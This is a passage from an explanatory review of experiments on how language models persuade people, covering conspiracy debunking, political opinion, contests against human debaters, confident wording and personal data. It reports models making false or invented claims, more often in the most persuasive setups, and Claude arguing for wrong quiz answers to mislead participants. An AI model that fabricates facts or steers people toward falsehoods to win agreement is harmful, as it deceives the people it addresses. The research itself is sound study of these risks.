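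The effect was only about half the usual size, as the content explanation predicts. It is harder to explain why it was even that large. The researchers sorted the models' sentences by strategy and compared them with those from conversations about older theories. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, sentences that used facts or logic were 9.7 percentage points less common. Sentences that stressed how much was still unknown were 7.2 points more common, sentences about credible sources 6.2 points, and questions that prompted reflection 5.2 points. More was known about the man accused of killing Kirk, and the mix of strategies in those conversations was close to that for older theories, with somewhat more about the harm that conspiracy theories cause.

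An argument about missing facts can still be a good one. A gunman's unexplained motive is not evidence of a plot, so someone who suspects a plot because of it has a reason to become less certain. These results therefore fit a content explanation that includes reasoning as well as facts. New theories may also be easier to weaken because believers have had little time to collect evidence for them. The conversations did not detectably raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because no clear one existed yet. After the Kirk assassination, trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points compared with the control group.

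Another group in each experiment read a list of 15 fact-checked pieces of information about the event, which contained much of the same information as the summary given to the model. Reading the list lowered belief by about 1 point compared with the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did after the Trump shooting (95% interval 1.5 to 9.7) and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk assassination (3.4 to 9.5). The Trump comparison is less reliable because 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation and none dropped out of the list group.

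So facts were not enough when nobody connected them to what the reader believed. The lists described what had happened but didn't address each reader's reasons for suspicion. The single message in *Just the Facts* did, and it kept most of the effect without any conversation. The experiments used different models and theories, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tailoring the message to the reader's beliefs matters more than the exchange of messages. A direct test would compare two equally well-argued messages, one written for the particular believer and the other for believers in general.

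## Do AI systems change political opinions by supplying more facts?

Conspiracy theories make claims that evidence can refute, which may explain why evidence weakens belief in them. Political opinions also depend on values. For example, whether someone should support a lower speed limit on their street depends partly on how much safer it would make the street and partly on how much delay they think that safety is worth. Some psychologists argue that people accept or reject political facts depending on whether those facts suit their side. If they are right, a chatbot should persuade more people by appealing to their values and identities than by citing figures.

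Two papers published in December 2025 tested whether using more facts makes language models more politically persuasive. In one study, researchers told models to use particular strategies, such as citing many facts or telling stories. In the other, researchers allowed some models to use facts and forbade others from doing so. Models that used more facts were more persuasive in both studies, although neither team completely isolated the effect of the facts.

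### Nineteen models and 707 political positions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the larger project, a set of three online experiments, between December 2024 and May 2025. Their total of 76,977 participants includes repeats, because many of the 42,357 people involved took part in more than one experiment. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were not a representative sample of the country, but weighting the key results by age, sex and education to match the census made no real difference.

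The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the largest models of early 2025. Each conversation was about one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration, housing and defence. With so many positions, the results are unlikely to depend on a few issues where one side had better evidence.

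Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its instructions on how to persuade, any extra training in persuasion, and whether it received personal data about the participant. Personal data added only about 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. Participants could stop after two turns and still get paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers caution that people may not sit through long, detailed political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

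### Eight instructions for persuading people

Each model received one of eight instructions:

- present plenty of facts and evidence
- draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- tell stories and share personal experiences
- show that other people agree, especially people similar to the participant
- connect the position to the person's moral values (moral reframing)
- use a mixture of techniques from debates in the UK Parliament
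- choose freely among all of these strategies
- simply be as persuasive as possible

The information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, was the most persuasive. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive, a difference of 2.3 points (95% interval 1.8 to 2.8). The next-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.4 points (0.9 to 1.8).

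Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the plain prompt. In moral reframing, a persuader presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds. If Maya cares about personal responsibility, for example, a model might say that drivers should take responsibility for the danger they create. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks people about their views and listens to the answers before making a case. Campaigners have used it on doorsteps to reduce prejudice against transgender people.

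These results don't show that the two techniques are weak in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see an AI as less empathetic than a human, which would particularly weaken its attempts to listen or share experiences. Deep canvassing also takes up part of a short conversation before the arguing starts. And a model can only reframe an issue around someone's values if it knows or correctly guesses them.

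A model given the plain prompt, which tells it only to be persuasive, will usually cite some facts anyway. The 2.3-point gap therefore measures the benefit of emphasizing facts more, and is little help in estimating how persuasive the models would have been without any.

### Training models to be more persuasive

The team also tried two ways of making models more persuasive than a prompt alone could. The first was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. The team used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, hoping the model would learn to imitate them.

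The second was a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, it chose one of at least 12 candidate replies from the chatbot.

In the second experiment, the researchers applied both methods to a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The reward model increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Fine-tuning increased it by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

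The reward model helped commercial models less, adding an average of 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Their developers had already trained them extensively, which may have made their candidate replies more alike and left the reward model with less variety to choose from.

Developers' post-training seems to affect a model's persuasiveness more than extra computing power does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Training a model with ten times as much computing power adds an estimated 1.6 points.

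The researchers trained the reward model only to predict changes of opinion, so it would have selected replies that used flattery or fear over factual ones if flattery or fear had changed people's opinions more. With the Llama models, it selected replies with slightly more factual claims, an average of 1.15 more per conversation.

### How the researchers counted claims

The team measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, by having GPT-4o list every such claim in the models' messages. It found 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The chatbot's point to Maya about a car's energy at 20 miles per hour would count as a claim, but "Every child deserves a safe street" would not. The invented statistic about child deaths would also count, because the total includes false claims. False claims were more common in the most persuasive conditions.

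Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so it is less clear how accurate GPT-4o's counts are for messages from models that write differently.

The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final opinions for each of the eight prompts, in four separate sets of conversations. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by 0.30 points for each additional claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

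The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be very weak or almost perfectly linear. An interval this wide is expected with only eight prompts in each set.

The team also estimated how much the number of claims explained the variation in persuasion across all their conditions. They first predicted the number of claims in a conversation from its combination of model, prompt, training and personal data. They then checked how well those predictions explained people's final opinions, compared with predictions of opinion change made directly from the same conditions. The claim counts accounted for 44% of the explainable variation, or 75% when the analysis included only models that their developers had already trained for conversation.

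### How far the number of claims goes

The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the conditions that produced them, and then looked at what happened in them. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, the effect was about 26 points, compared with 15.

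These 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, while the overall average was 5.6. The difference is 16.9 claims, and 16.9 × 0.30 is about 5.1 points. The slope therefore predicts about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. (In a July 2025 draft, Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly different figures, including 22.1 claims and a correlation of 0.76, but the conclusion is the same.)

The slope does much worse at predicting the benefit of the reward model.

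| Comparison | Extra claims per conversation | Extra points the slope predicts | Extra points observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive setups and the average conversation | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Llama models with and without the reward model | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
| Commercial models with and without the reward model, third experiment | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For the Llama models, the additional claims would account for only about 15% of the improvement. The reward model may have selected replies with claims more relevant to the participant, clearer arguments, or more emotional appeal. The claim counts don't show which, so the reward model results are weaker evidence for the importance of facts than they first appear.

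The slope also describes differences between conditions and does not explain why the conversations worked. At 0.30 points per claim, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation would account for about 1.7 points of its 9.4-point effect. Taken literally, the slope implies that a conversation with no claims would still have an effect of 7.7 points.

That figure is probably too high, because the first few facts may matter much more than the twentieth, and a straight line would then underestimate what facts contribute. But the calculation shows that the 44% is easy to misread, since facts could explain much of why one chatbot is more persuasive than another and still explain only a small part of the average effect. The rest might come from arguments without checkable facts, the chatbot's manner, or participants giving the answer they think the researchers want.

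### Why this is only an association

The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, the models and the training, but not the number of claims. Random assignment still rules out some alternative explanations. Curious people, for example, might ask more questions, receive more claims in reply, and also be easier to persuade, which could skew a comparison between conversations with many claims and conversations with few. But curious people were equally likely to get any of the eight prompts, so curiosity can't explain the differences between prompts.

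However, the prompts changed other things besides the number of claims. A model told to present plenty of evidence might also sound more like an expert. If people respond to the expert tone, persuasion will rise with the number of claims even if the claims have no effect. The information prompt consistently produced the most claims and was the most persuasive, so anything else unusual about it that made it persuasive would strengthen the correlation.

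Hackenburg and colleagues call information density a key mechanism behind the persuasion. This is plausible, particularly because the link between the two appears across different prompts, models and types of training. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Its lead over the August 2024 version was also largest under the information prompt. But a model that gives more facts when asked may also present them better. A more direct test would randomly assign the number of claims while keeping the replies' length and tone the same.

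### What happened when models could not use facts

The other paper comes closer to a removal test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, chose the issue that mattered most to them, and explained their views on it. After a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, they rated their preference again.

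Every group in the election experiments had a persuasive conversation, so the results measure the gap between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other. That gap can't be compared directly with effects measured against a control group. For example, if each model moved people 5 points towards the candidate it argued for, the gap would be 10 points.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the models not to use facts.

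| Election | Gap with facts (95% interval) | Change without facts (95% interval) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) | 4.2 |
| Poland | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) | 2.2 |

Banning facts shrank the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. This fits well with *Just the Facts*, in which a similar ban removed most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs. The drop also suggests that the 7.7-point figure implied by Hackenburg and colleagues' slope is too high, although their study measured something different.

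Here too, the ban covered reasoning as well as facts. Lin and colleagues had two language models rate the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies. The restricted models cited less evidence, and they also did less to make people think critically about the issue and to answer likely objections in advance.

One restricted model instead compared Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, to a seasoned captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy. Another praised the determination of his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre, and talked about hope and security. This is gentle, rather empty campaign language. The researchers had told the models to be positive and respectful, so these examples don't include attempts to frighten or anger people. The experiment shows that facts and reasons persuade better than pleasant metaphors, but it is poor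 evidence about how well facts would do against a skilled attempt to exploit voters' fears.

The ban on facts may also have made the models clumsy, but another part of the Polish experiment counts against that explanation. Some models were told equally firmly not to adapt their messages to the participant's views, concerns or questions. Their gap was only 1.6 points smaller than that of the unrestricted models, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval for the change, −6.0 to 2.9). The interval is wide, but banning facts seems to have reduced the gap more than banning tailoring did.

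That result is a little surprising because, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, answering a believer's own reasons seemed to matter a lot. One possible explanation is that voters can learn new facts from a general case for a candidate, whereas a general case against a conspiracy theory often doesn't address the particular evidence that convinced the believer.

The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, people who talked to a model supporting Poilievre were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to a model supporting Carney. When the models were barred from using facts, that difference fell to 2.9 points. For Carney, the difference fell from 8.4 to 4.4 points, but this drop could be due to chance. In Poland, banning facts made no detectable difference to how people said they would vote in the first round. Small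 changes in preference often aren't enough to change someone's vote, which makes effects on voting intentions harder to detect.

Lin and colleagues used several models, so their results are less likely to be specific to one. In Canada, models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families produced similar gaps when they could use facts.

Participants may also have trusted the models more than they would trust a campaign. In the US experiment, they read that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper describes them as aware that it would try to persuade them. If the models' apparent neutrality helped, the gaps could be larger than an openly partisan chatbot would produce. But in *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, so the effect of apparent neutrality may be small.

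### Larger effects on less familiar questions

If facts are what persuade people, they should have more effect on people who know less to begin with. Lin and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In the US presidential experiment, with 2,306 participants, the gap between the two groups was only 2.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). Most American voters already knew a lot about Donald Trump and had firm opinions of him. The gaps in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large.

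The largest gap came from an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on the proposal, those who talked to a model arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to a model arguing against it (17.0 to 28.5).

People with strong views also shifted their positions. This part of the experiment did have a control group, which discussed whether cats are better than dogs. Among strong opponents, the model arguing for legalisation increased support by 14.8 points compared with the control group (6.0 to 23.7). Among strong supporters, the model arguing against it reduced support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). These groups were fairly small, with 99 opponents and 209 supporters, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply reject facts that don't suit their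 side.

Lack of knowledge may explain the larger effects, but so may weak attachment to the issue. People usually care less about an obscure ballot proposal than about who becomes president, and a voter with little at stake may accept any reasonable-sounding argument. The experiments also used different models and instructions. To separate knowledge from attachment, researchers would need to measure what people knew about an issue before the conversation, then check whether the facts new to them were the ones that changed their minds.

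## Why does AI out-persuade skilled humans?

If chatbots persuade by citing facts, a well-prepared human should be able to compete with them, since people can cite facts too. In early studies, humans did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' average advantage was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

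That average covers very different experiments. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When the researchers analysed model, topic and format together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 results are too few to support much of a conclusion. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI outperforms humans in newer results because recent studies test stronger models in live conversation.

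Two comparisons of GPT-4 with humans fit that reading. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested written messages on 4,955 people and found GPT-4 about as persuasive as human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a live chat experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human persuaders. GPT-4 made more arguments and wrote more, while the humans were better at asking questions. But only 33 people took part, and they were pretending to consider decisions such as going vegan.

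### Laypeople, tournament winners, canvassers and debaters

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave humans a much better chance. In three experiments on political opinions, participants each discussed one of ten UK policy positions, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers instructed every AI to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in their 2025 project.

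They recruited four groups of humans to compete with the models:

- 132 laypeople from an online survey panel, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth
- 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 people
- 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers
- 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions

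The debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers among the tournament winners, canvassers and debaters could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
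| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The humans persuaded people, and the skilled debaters had nearly twice the effect of the laypeople. But AI had a larger effect, about 12.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

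The researchers estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments to check whether a few individuals matched AI despite the lower human average. The best individual, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI. The estimation method pulls unusual scores towards the group average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's by the usual standard, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

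AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). One would expect this if AI won by telling people things they didn't know, but the difference is small.

The format put the humans at some disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the humans couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers would reply faster. Debaters usually speak and canvassers usually meet people in person, so typing may hide some of their skill.

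### Coaching the debaters

If the models had won through a technique that humans could copy, the debaters should have improved after studying it. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

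The coached debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but they gained only about 1.0 point in persuasive effect (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. They reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The debaters had evidently noticed how many claims the AI made and tried to make more themselves. But they had started from about three claims per conversation, so a 54% increase added only about 1.6. Typing speed probably limited how many they could add. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once.

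### Holding the AI to human speed

The researchers therefore tried the reverse and slowed some of the models to the debaters' pace. These models waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages averaging about 51 words.

Models instructed to be brief often wrote more or fewer words than intended, so each day the researchers reset the target length to (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already completed. For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 61 by the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. This matched the average length over the whole experiment, but not the length of each message.

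When the models were limited to human length and speed, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted models were 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted ones (2.8 to 5.5), even though conversations with both lasted about the same number of turns.

This is the strongest evidence about why AI out-persuades skilled humans, because the researchers randomly assigned people to restricted or unrestricted models. It counts against explanations that would apply equally to short messages. For example, if the models were unusually good at finding people's weak spots, they should have been able to use some of that skill in 51 words, as advertisers do in fewer. But the models were told to give information, so the experiment can't show how persuasive they would have been if they had tried to exploit people.

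### How much does each extra claim add?

The restriction reduced the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. If those 25 extra claims accounted for the whole 4.2-point difference, each added about 0.17 points. That is a little over half of the 0.30 points per claim that the researchers estimated in 2025, when conversations averaged only 5.6 claims. Extra claims therefore seem to add less when a conversation already contains many.

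A simple model of this is that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 to 37 claims takes about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 2.6 points. Each claim between 12 and 24 would then add about 0.22 points, and each between 24 and 48 about 0.11. On this estimate, the coached debaters' 54% increase in claims should have gained them about 1.6 points. Their actual gain of 1.0 is well within the margin of error.

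But the estimate fails on the most important comparison, between the coached debaters and the restricted AI.

| Persuader in the second experiment | Claims per conversation | Words per conversation | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | about 4.6 | about 290 | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | about 12 | about 330 | 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | about 37 | about 1,900 | 13.8 |

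The word counts are rough because they are the average message length multiplied by the average number of turns. Even so, the restricted AI made well over twice as many claims as the debaters. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points, the AI should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. Instead they tied, and the interval around the difference between them excludes a lead that large.

Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose claims that mattered more to the listener or connected them with better reasoning. Alternatively, the amount of text may matter more than the number of checkable facts in it, since the debaters and the restricted AI wrote about the same amount. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the conversations didn't reduce the effect, which gives some reason to doubt that length matters so much. But the shorter conversations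 still averaged 588 words, far more than the debaters wrote.

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize the overall pattern across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close among the humans alone and among the AI models alone.

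A fit this close is easier to obtain with group averages, which smooth out the differences between individual conversations. The researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and the human groups also differed in training, preparation and motivation. A champion debater who cites more facts than a survey worker probably also argues better.

They also adjusted statistically for the number of claims to test whether AI kept an advantage. When they left out the restricted AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (95% interval for the difference, −3.0 to 1.1). When they included it, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference clearly differs from zero. Like the comparison with the coached debaters, the second estimate suggests that humans persuade slightly more per claim and that AI wins because it makes so many claims.

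### What else the restriction changed

The main weakness of the speed test is that it changed three things at once. The restricted messages were shorter, arrived more slowly and contained fewer claims. A person who waits a minute and a half for each short reply may lose interest, whatever the reply contains. Long messages might also persuade by looking thorough, which would make length a heuristic cue.

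Participants' ratings of their conversation partner help somewhat to separate these explanations. The restriction lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned by about 11.8 points each, ratings of feeling understood by 6.8, and ratings of enjoyment by 6.4. The researchers conclude that the restriction acted mainly on information and less on warmth. That is fair, but the drop in warmth was more than half as large as the drop in information, so it could have contributed too. Also, people who were impressed by a message's length might well rate its arguments as strong.

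Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like, which may have made them readier to disagree with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, so participants in the experiments may have seen little point in trying to change it.

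If the same thing happened in the political conversations, part of AI's lead came from listeners who didn't bother to object. That would be neither persuasion by evidence nor quite exploitation of a bias, although it would help bad arguments as much as good ones. However, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* found that a chatbot was more persuasive when people thought it was human, so seeming human probably isn't the main reason the restricted models lost their lead.

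### Does AI win by sounding certain?

Another explanation is that language models persuade because they write with more conviction than people do. Liu, Salvi and colleagues proposed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), after an experiment with 1,242 people. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and future events. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

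For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
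| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. It raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The gain was smaller because there was much less room for improvement. Truth does seem to have helped, since Claude corrected about 41% of the errors people would have made alone but talked them out of only about 22% of their correct answers.

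To find out why Claude did better than the humans, the researchers counted maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express the highest degree of something. Claude scored 0.15 higher than the humans on their measure of maximizers, and each extra unit was associated with about 10.4 points more agreement. The researchers multiplied these two figures to estimate that maximizers contributed about 1.5 points to Claude's advantage.

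In an analysis that considered several features of the writing together, maximizers accounted for only 1.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7) of Claude's overall advantage of about 7.9. Message length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, more than three times as much, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9. Because Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, few conversations were similar enough in length to show what length did on its own. The estimate for maximizers is more precise, but that doesn't show that they matter more than length.

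Other results fit the conviction explanation poorly. Hedging words such as "maybe" had no clear link with agreement, though they should reduce it if certainty persuades. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude did but was less persuasive overall. It beat the humans from the original experiment only when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues warn that counting words ignores how a writer uses them, and that maximizers may stand in for an unmeasured feature of AI writing.

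In the political experiments of 2026, little of AI's lead remained after the adjustment for claims. If confident language gave AI an advantage on top of its facts, more of the lead should have remained. The restricted models were also not told to sound less confident, and a short message can be as emphatic as a long one. Still, this evidence is indirect. If models sound most confident when they are listing facts, adjusting for the number of facts will also hide the effect of confidence.

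A persuader's conviction may matter more in a quiz than in a debate. A trivia question often depends on a single fact that the quiz taker can't check, so how sure the persuader sounds is one of the few clues available. In a debate about the pension age, the listener can weigh several reasons.

Even in the quiz, Claude's confidence was less persuasive once people had caught Claude misleading them. Claude's lead over the humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each later question, mostly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. So people used evidence about Claude's reliability when they had it, but someone who hears a single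 set of claims about an unfamiliar policy usually has no such evidence.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two political experiments and five months after those in the third. AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had also faded substantially. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up before the experiments, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't, so the exact figure is less reliable than the immediate results.

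This decline is much steeper than in the first conspiracy experiment of 2024. It is closer to the decline in the 2025 political experiments, where GPT-4o's persuasive effect had shrunk by more than half after one month.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, the decline suggests that many participants hadn't absorbed the case deeply. Few people could remember 37 claims from a 14-minute chat, let alone think them all through. Another possible reason is that people keep hearing from both sides on political subjects such as immigration and assisted dying, more than they do on most old conspiracies.

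The decline also limits how much of AI's lead over humans can have lasted. AI's own effect had fallen to 1.9 points, so it could still be 4.6 points ahead of the debaters only if the debaters had ended up moving people away from the position they argued for. A 4.6-point lead would therefore matter most to a campaign that could reach voters shortly before they decided.

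## Do personal data give the AI a psychological lever?

Fears about the use of personal data in politics grew after widely publicized claims that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used "microtargeting" in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Microtargeting means matching a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, and a chatbot can do it for each person at almost no cost. If chatbots persuade by exploiting personal weaknesses, they should be much more persuasive when they have data about the person. One experiment with GPT-4 seemed to find this, but larger experiments have found that personal data add little.

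### Answering a reason and fitting a profile

"Tailoring" can mean answering a person's own reasons, as in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, or fitting an appeal to a profile of the person.

Suppose Maya opposes the 20 mph limit because she thinks slower cars pollute more. A chatbot needs only that reason to answer her. If it also has data showing that she is an anxious mother with one son, it could talk about him instead of pollution.

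That would not necessarily be exploitation, because the danger to children may be a good reason for her to change her mind. An experiment that only compares a model with and without personal data can't show whether a bad argument would have worked just as well.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings on personalization conflict partly because researchers personalize in different ways. It cites a scheme that distinguishes between fitting a message's content to a person and signalling that the message was made for them. A signal might persuade people by getting their attention, even if the argument stays the same.

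### When knowing the person can help

Personal data can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half the residents of Maya's city are parents, and a chatbot can argue for the lower limit by citing either safety or noise. The numbers in this invented example are persuasive effects in points.

| Argument | Parents | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 6 | 9 |
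| Noise | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Whichever works better for each group | 12 | 8 | 10 |

Without personal data, the chatbot should use the safety argument on everyone, for an average effect of 9 points. Data identifying the parents would raise the average to 10, a gain of only 1 point, even though parents respond twice as strongly to one argument as to the other. The data might add even less in a conversation, where the chatbot has time to make both arguments or ask people what worries them.

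Early studies of language models had mixed results on how much personalization helps. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) review this work, most of it from 2024, in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. In several studies, people rated messages as more persuasive when a model had matched them to the reader. Others found no benefit, including a 2024 study of political microtargeting by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts.

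Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates how persuasive a message seems from how far it shifts an attitude, because earlier experiments had found that a message can do one without the other. In Caffier and colleagues' own donation experiments, a post's persuasiveness rating correlated with the money it raised at only 0.34 in one experiment and 0.38 in the other.

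### The debate experiment

The best-known evidence that personal data help comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024 for short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. There were 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each debate went as follows:

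1. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them an opponent, a topic and a side to argue, whatever their own view.
3. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.
4. Both sides wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, with three or four minutes for each.
5. Participants rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

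In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's answers from the first step. The prompt told GPT-4 to use them "astutely" to choose arguments more likely to persuade that person.

The researchers measured how much the odds of agreeing more with the opponent differed from those in debates between two humans without personal data.

| Opponent | Difference in odds (95% interval) |
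|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to 23.0%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (26.0% to 160.7%) |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. An 81% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 40% of people ended up on their opponent's side after debating a human, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81% gives 1.21, so about 55% would end up on the opponent's side. On the five-point scale, GPT-4 with personal data beat humans without it by an average of 0.36 points (0.12 to 0.60), or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

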